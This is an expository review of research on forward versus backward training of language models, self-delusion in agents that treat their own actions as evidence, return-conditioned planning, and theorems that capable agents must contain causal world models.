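A model with a higher loss isn't necessarily worse at using what it has learned. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 20 years of neuroscience papers, either as published or reversed letter by letter. The backward models had higher perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) at every size. They then tested the models on BrainBench, 200 pairs of abstracts in which one version reports a study's real result and the other a false one. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. The backward models were slightly more accurate than the forward ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the largest models of both kinds beat human experts.

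Reversing the letters also changes how the text divides into tokens, so the forward and backward models were not trained on quite the same tokens. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment but reversed the order of the tokens rather than the letters. The forward models again had slightly lower perplexity. The average gap, divided by its standard deviation across texts, was 0.19 for the smallest models and 0.67 for the largest. Direction still made no significant difference to accuracy on BrainBench. The forward models no longer agreed better than the backward models with human experts about which questions were hard, as they had in the earlier study.

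The 2025 paper also proves that a perfect model has the same total loss for *any* fixed order of the tokens. To test this, the team trained models on text shuffled the same way every time. These models did far worse than the forward and backward models, with a gap more than twice its standard deviation. Luo and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which these networks weigh the tokens they have already read. In the forward and backward models, attention is concentrated on tokens that are very near or very far away. Reversing a text keeps neighbouring words together, but shuffling separates them. One order can therefore be much harder for a network to learn than another for reasons unrelated to time.

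Luo and colleagues also object that the experiment with primes reversed the logic of a calculation rather than the order of its tokens. But Papadopoulos and colleagues describe reading the same lines from the last token to the first, which is all that the chain rule requires.

The forward advantage also appears in much larger models. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained matched forward and backward models with up to 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. The larger backward model scored 62 per cent on a test of common sense and 39 per cent on trivia questions, while the matching forward model scored 67 and 57 per cent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that tests designed for forward models may understate the backward model's abilities.

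Over whole texts, the chain rule makes the text before a token as informative about it, on average, as the text after it. Their explanation for the backward model's higher loss, that the earlier text is more informative on average, therefore can't be right. The difference has to be in how easily a model learns to use the text on each side.

Part of the difficulty may come from the design of the network. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) paired random eight-character strings so that each first string determined the second, but each second string had five possible first strings. Predicting the first string from the second therefore has a minimum loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch ended 0.91 nats above the minimum loss for predicting the second string and 2.07 nats above the minimum for predicting the first. This gap of 1.16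 nats shrank to 0.22 in a simpler network that takes in the whole string at once. It also nearly vanished in a GPT-2 model that had already learned from ordinary text, so it isn't a fixed property of the design. The model wrote its answer from left to right in both tasks, so the experiment tests how models learn one-to-many relations, not how they read backwards.

### Is the training objective blind to direction?

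Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the training loss is symmetric between the two directions, because it sums −ln p over the tokens and has no term that favours either end of the text. The paper proves that for any network reading a text, a relabelled network has the same loss on the reversed text. But the proof reverses both the text and the direction in which the network reads it, which gives back the original task. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's further claim that forward and backward models should learn equally fast, and the experiments contradict that claim.

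The paper also distinguishes how hard a sequence is to predict from how much it differs from its own reversal. Suppose a lamp changes colour every minute. Nine times out of ten it follows the order red, green, blue and back to red, and otherwise it goes the opposite way. The next colour is as hard to predict as the previous one, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty per change in either direction. Yet anyone who knows the usual order can soon tell whether a film of the lamp is running backwards, because each change provides about 2.5 bits of evidence on average.

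*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (Sagawa, 2026) measures this second asymmetry with a single forward model, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a text and to the same text reversed. The measure corresponds to entropy production in physics, and its average over texts the model generates can't be negative. Reversing the text token by token mainly produces bad grammar, so Sagawa reversed the order of the sentences and left each one intact. The values from GPT-2 tended to be higher for passages that describe a chain of causes than for passages whose sentences could come in any order. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, gave a similar result.

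Taguchi (2026), in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, replies that this number has no meaningful zero for a single passage written by another model. Taguchi scored the four sentences of each passage in all 24 possible orders and ranked the original order among them. The original order usually ranked high whether or not the passage described causes. Causal order accounted for only 8 to 15 per cent of its distance from the middle rank, and the rest came from its being the order in which the passage was written. Language models had written all the passages, and "causal" meant only that the prompt had asked for a causal sequence.

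### Word order and physical time

These experiments reverse the order of text, but they don't reverse anything in time. The order of text can already differ from the order of events, as when a writer mentions a broken glass before the cat that knocked it over. When Yin and colleagues gave their backward model the end of a story, it filled in what led up to that ending, but it wrote the earlier sentences after the later ones. The models don't find a direction either, since each one reads in the order its designers chose. Someone has to compare two models to learn which order is easier.

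The gap might still have something to do with causes. Ebtekar and Hutter cite the result of Papadopoulos and colleagues and suggest, without testing the idea, that learning algorithms "might take advantage of the causal structure". In their toy universe, only the backward probabilities of a step depend on what happened earlier.

The walker in that universe starts at 0 and makes two random moves of −1, 0 or +1. Forwards, each move adds 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and the same rule applies at every position. Backwards, the last position has 2.20 bits of uncertainty, the one before it then has 0.97, and the first has none. Both directions add up to 3.17 bits, but the backward rule is more complicated. A walker now at 2 must have come from 1, while a walker now at 0 could have come from −1, 0 or 1. In a longer walk, the backward probabilities also depend on how long ago the walker started.

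To test the hypothesis, researchers could simulate many histories of this kind, record only the visible states, and train matched forward and backward models on them. They could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly and measure how far above it each model's loss ends up. If causal structure helps learners, the forward models should get closer to the minimum with the same amount of training. The advantage should switch to the backward models if the special starting condition is placed at the end of the history, and disappear if the visible states start at maximum entropy.

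Researchers could also change the walker's starting point after both models have learned the original histories. By the chain rule, two perfect models would still have equal total losses on the new histories. But the forward model would only need to correct its prediction of the first position, while the backward model would need to correct its predictions for many steps. The hypothesis therefore predicts the forward model will adapt faster. If the gap appeared in text but not in simulated histories, the explanation based on speakers and listeners would become more likely.

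## A sequence model that treats its own actions as evidence: planning and world models

The language models in the reversed-text experiments only had to predict. A model that also acts produces part of the sequence it predicts from, so it can mistakenly treat its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces this error to the model not treating its actions as interventions.

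Suppose a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an expert who knows where it is goes to the correct side 90 per cent of the time. A sequence model learns from recordings that show where the expert went and whether the prize was there, but not what the expert knew. As a predictor, the model works well. When the expert goes left, the probability that the prize is on the left is

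(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now the model takes the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks each side half the time. Suppose it picks left. If this move enters the sequence like any other, the same formula gives a 90 per cent probability that the prize is on the left. But the model's choice had no connection with the prize's location, so the prize is on the left only 50 per cent of the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

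Treating the move as an intervention removes the error. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the prize's position to the expert's move, and do(left) cuts it. The factors 0.9 and 0.1 drop out of the formula, which leaves

P(prize left | do(left)) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

Without the intervention, the error grows. If the model moves again before it receives an observation, it repeats its first choice 82 per cent of the time. After two moves to the left, it assigns the left side a probability of 98.8 per cent.

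### When losing looks like winning

Observations don't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model that imitates this expert plays machine 3. The odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, change by these factors:

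| Result | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 18 | 3 |
| Loss | 2 | 1/3 |

Playing machine 3 makes the model more confident that machine 3 is the best, even when it loses. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine when that machine is the best, so the model treats its own choice as evidence, and this outweighs the evidence from the loss. In one simulated run, the model played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won only five times, though machine 1 was the best. In another run, it played mostly machine 2. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and ended up mostly playing machine 1 in all three runs.

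An ordinary sequence model can't make this distinction unless it is trained to. Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, in which the model predicts the expert's next move and then makes its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals the correct move, and the training penalises the model for having given it a low probability. The sequence continues from the model's own move, so the model learns that its moves carry no information about the hidden fact.

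This method needs an available expert, and Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem. If the model goes right where the recorded expert went left, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with a move to the right may come from a case where the prize was on the other side.

They also applied the argument to language models. A restaurant's chatbot without information about the menu might guess that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, then treat its own sentence as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The effect should be small when the observations already reveal the hidden fact, because the model's own words then add no evidence.

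*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) compares self-delusion with a known problem in self-driving cars. In recordings of human drivers, a brake light on the dashboard often comes on just before more braking, because a hazard on the road causes both. A model that copies the drivers may learn to brake because the light is on, whether or not there is a hazard.

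### Asking for a high score

Some planners work entirely by prediction. The best known is the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns from recorded attempts at a task and the total reward, or *return*, of each. A user then specifies a high return, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it.

Suppose half the people in the recordings took a safe $40, and the other half chose a lottery ticket that pays $100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recording with a return of $100 contains a ticket, so a model asked for $100 always chooses one. It earns $10 on average instead of the safe $40. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, 2022) explains that conditioning on the return ignores the fact that some attempts reach a high return only through luck.

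Ortega and colleagues explain the error the same way they explain self-delusion. Choosing a goal is also an action, and conditioning on success gives the model false information about hidden facts. Whenever the expert went left and found the prize, the prize was on the left. A model that conditions on finding the prize is therefore certain of success whichever way it goes, and it is wrong half the time.

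A planner should instead set each action in turn and compare the average results, which are $10 for the ticket and $40 for the safe payment. Paster's method, ESPER, stays closer to the original approach. It groups recordings and targets a high *average* return within a group, which removes the effect of luck. In the puzzle game 2048 and in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, ESPER's returns were much closer to the targets.

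According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), asking for a high return favours actions with a good best case over actions with a good average. The method still works if the environment has almost no randomness, or if the requested return suits the best policy. A model asked for $40 would take the safe payment, but someone would first have to know to ask for $40.

Some robots use a related method in which they predict a future and then work out which action goes with it. Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that, with perfect training, this method only reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. In the lottery example, the model would imagine a return of $40 in half of cases, $0 in 45 per cent and $100 in 5 per cent. It would choose the safe payment when it imagined $40 and the ticket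 otherwise, so it would buy a ticket half the time, as the people in the recordings did.

Comparing actions would do better, but recordings don't always contain the information this requires. Suppose a demonstrator always presses the left of two buttons, and the right one might pay $1 more or $1 less. The recordings are the same either way. If a learner presses the right button with probability q, its average loss compared with the best choice, called its *regret*, is $(1 − q) if the right button pays more and $q if it pays less. In at least one of these cases, the regret is 50 cents or more. Pressing the right button once as a test would show which button pays more. Yu proves a general version of this result, in which every learner that only watches has some regret in the worst case, while one informative intervention can make zero regret possible.

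### What an agent that copes with change must know

These examples show how an agent can fail when it lacks causal knowledge. They don't show that every successful agent has it, since good habits alone might be enough. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that habits are not enough if the agent has to cope with a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings.

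Suppose an agent makes one decision, which does not affect the rest of the environment. The environment is a causal graph whose variables each have a finite number of values, and the best decision must depend on the graph's probabilities. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value or reversing it, or chooses at random between several interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions.

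If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward. This holds for almost all environments, except some finely tuned ones. If the agent has some regret, its decisions identify an approximate causal model. When the regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the graph may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

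To extract the model, Richens and Everitt look for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a woman bets on whether it will rain, without seeing the sky or a barometer. Rain follows 80 per cent of low barometer readings but occurs on only 20 per cent of days overall. We tell her that with probability q we will force the needle to "low", and that otherwise we will make it rain. Forcing the needle does not affect the weather, so the probability of rain is

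0.2q + (1 − q)

This falls to one half when q is 62.5 per cent. If she stops betting on rain at that point, her behaviour shows that she gives rain a 20 per cent chance after someone has forced the needle. If she thought that a low needle caused rain, she would bet on rain whatever q was.

Richens and Everitt also recovered causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They note that agents that cope with fewer kinds of change may need less causal knowledge. Their proof does not cover decisions that affect the reward by changing the world, which most plans involve, but they expect the theorem to extend to such decisions.

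### Reading a world model from an agent's goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents whose actions do change the world. Here a world model is a list of the probabilities of each possible next state, given the present state and action. They assume that:

- there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change;
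- the agent can see the whole state and doesn't act at random;
- for every goal made up of at most n steps, including "either this or that" goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The agent's choices then determine every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability P of 30 per cent, an agent with δ = 0.1 has an error of at most about 7 percentage points when n = 101, and about 2 points when n = 1,001. For a rare event with P = 0.1 per cent, the error at n = 101 can be almost five times P, so the agent might know almost nothing about the event.

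Richens and colleagues again find a point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot has a key that opens a stiff lock 30 per cent of the time. The robot has to try it 20 times, but its first move commits it to one of two outcomes, either at most k successes or more than k. These are its chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 58% |
| 6 | 61% | 39% |

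The best robot turns down "at most 5" but chooses "at most 6". This gives an estimate of 6/20, or 30 per cent, even though no one has watched the robot try the lock.

A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is often cited as proof that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that its "model" can be a rule that does the same thing in every state. They also prove that their own result fails for agents that care only about the next moment, because such an agent's choices can be perfect without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

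They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, their agent failed some goals completely, which violates the third assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

### What the theorems leave open

The agent in the 2025 theorem can see the whole state, so no hidden fact can influence both its actions and their results. This rules out the situation that produces self-delusion. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act at random, provided δ is less than one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose its first move by tossing a coin, and the move would reveal nothing.

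Cifuentes's theorem seems too strong, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. He explains that the goals have no time limit, so after the first move the agent can wander at random until it reaches every state it needs. It needs to know the odds only when it makes the first move. The goals also refer to the actual states, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it would not always need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also thinks a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

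In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent's regret is low on average, and allows it to behave randomly. He recovers what would happen if the agent took each action, provided that choosing an action is at least approximately an intervention. This is less than a full causal account. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. The same patients might respond to both, or each medicine might cure a different half. An agent can always choose well without knowing which is true, so its behaviour can't show whether a patient cured by one medicine would also have recovered with the other. Nayebi adds that no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

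*World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that behaviour alone does not always identify the world model. If an agent is not competent across the required range of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The paper therefore certifies the model only at the transitions that matter most to the agent's success.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that in the earlier theorems, the agent receives its task or its changed environment as an input. An agent that has to infer these from experience needs a memory, and the paper examines what that memory must contain.

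Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with it. This information also doesn't always include the causes of everything the agent sees. If each state contains both a barometer reading and the weather, the transition probabilities generally don't reveal whether one affects the other within the same moment. An agent needs such knowledge to cope with changes to the environment, but not to pursue new goals.

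The theorems also assume that influence runs from past to future, either in the arrows of a causal graph or in the rule that takes a state and an action to the next state, so they don't explain why it does.

### Do trained world models know what their actions do?

The theorems concern competent agents, so they don't guarantee that a model trained to predict recordings has learned what actions do. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model can predict what will probably happen when a demonstrator acts as usual and still be wrong about the effects of other actions. It adds that when the recordings aren't enough to determine those effects, testers have to carry out the alternative actions from the same starting point.

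*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models by changing the goal while keeping the physics the same. In a task called Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The expert in the recordings moves towards the block whenever the block is far away, so a model can predict what happens next from the agent's position, without using the action it is given as input. Nam and colleagues then used the same model to plan for Avoid-T, where the agent has to keep away from the block. The positions and movements in this task appear in the recordings, but many combinations of them are rare there.

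They built eight such variants of four tasks and found failures in all the main types of model they tried. To look for the cause, they kept the state fixed, replaced the expert's action with others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The predictions changed less where the goal had strongly constrained what the expert did.

This fits the explanation that the models had partly learned the expert's habits, but a weak response doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong. Some failures also had another source. When Nam and colleagues gave simpler models the true positions of everything instead of images, planning worked about as well as before, or better, in variants that needed only free movement, including Avoid-T. It still got worse in variants that involved handling objects, where prediction errors often rose 10- to 1,000-fold.

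More varied recordings seem to help world models. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) pushed the agents in its training data to explore rather than simply pursue their goals. With more exploration, both the causal graph inferred from the data and the world model's predictions in new conditions tended to be more accurate. Errors in the graph and in the predictions had a correlation of 0.59, but this vanished when the amount of exploration was held fixed. Supplying a graph didn't significantly help any of the models tested and made one worse. In this study, the world models benefited from exploration rather than from an explicit causal graph.

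A simulator allows a more direct method. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save the simulator's exact state and run it twice from there, once with an action and once without, keeping even the random noise the same. The difference between the two futures is the effect of the action, and they train a world model to predict it. Loewer's formula for influence makes a similar comparison by holding the large-scale present fixed and changing only the decision.

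Resani and Shi first tried this in an artificial system of four objects and three irrelevant variables. The irrelevant variables had a 0.95 correlation with the action during training, and the correlation was reversed in the test. One model had to select a single variable as the place where the action entered the system, and it selected an irrelevant one in every test case. After training on which variables changed immediately in the paired runs, it found the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases. The model with the lowest prediction error had no way of representing where the action entered, so prediction error alone would not have revealed the problem.

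In one test with images as input, training on the differences lowered the error in predicted physical effects by 13.5 per cent relative to a model that saw the same pairs of runs but never compared them. Training a model this way from scratch made its ordinary predictions less accurate, but adding the method to an already trained model avoided this. The method also requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, because nobody can reset a real kitchen or road that precisely.

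### When a choice is evidence

The main consequence of Ortega and colleagues' analysis for planning is that a planner should learn about the past from its observations and not from its own free choices. Ramsey said much the same about people deliberating. But a recorded action can still be evidence if whoever chose it knew something the planner doesn't.

Suppose the expert looking for the prize first moves left, and the model then takes over. The expert's move makes it 90 per cent likely that the prize is on the left. If the model then also goes left, the probability should stay at 90 per cent, but a model that counted its own move as further evidence would raise it to 98.8 per cent. The planner therefore needs a record of who made each move. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating an observed symbol and the same symbol chosen by the model as two different symbols.

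A planner's earlier choices can be informative if it has forgotten the reasons for them. A robot might leave a light on because a camera image showed someone in the room, and later delete the image. Its record of leaving the light on is then evidence that someone was there. While the robot still has the image, the record adds no evidence, because the choice depended on the person only through the image.

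The other exception arises when the model's choice affects the hidden fact or when someone else has predicted that choice. Ortega and colleagues note that if the prize's position depended on the model's move, the move would still carry information about the prize even when treated as an intervention. Prediction is a harder case because the hidden fact is already settled when the model moves, as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a host predicts the model's move correctly 80 per cent of the time and puts the prize on the other side. A planner that treats its move as unconnected with the prize assigns itself a 50 per cent chance of finding it, but succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. To avoid this mistake, its causal graph has to include the way it makes decisions, as in functional decision theory. It could then calculate that tossing a coin the host can't predict would raise its chance of finding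 the prize to 50 per cent.
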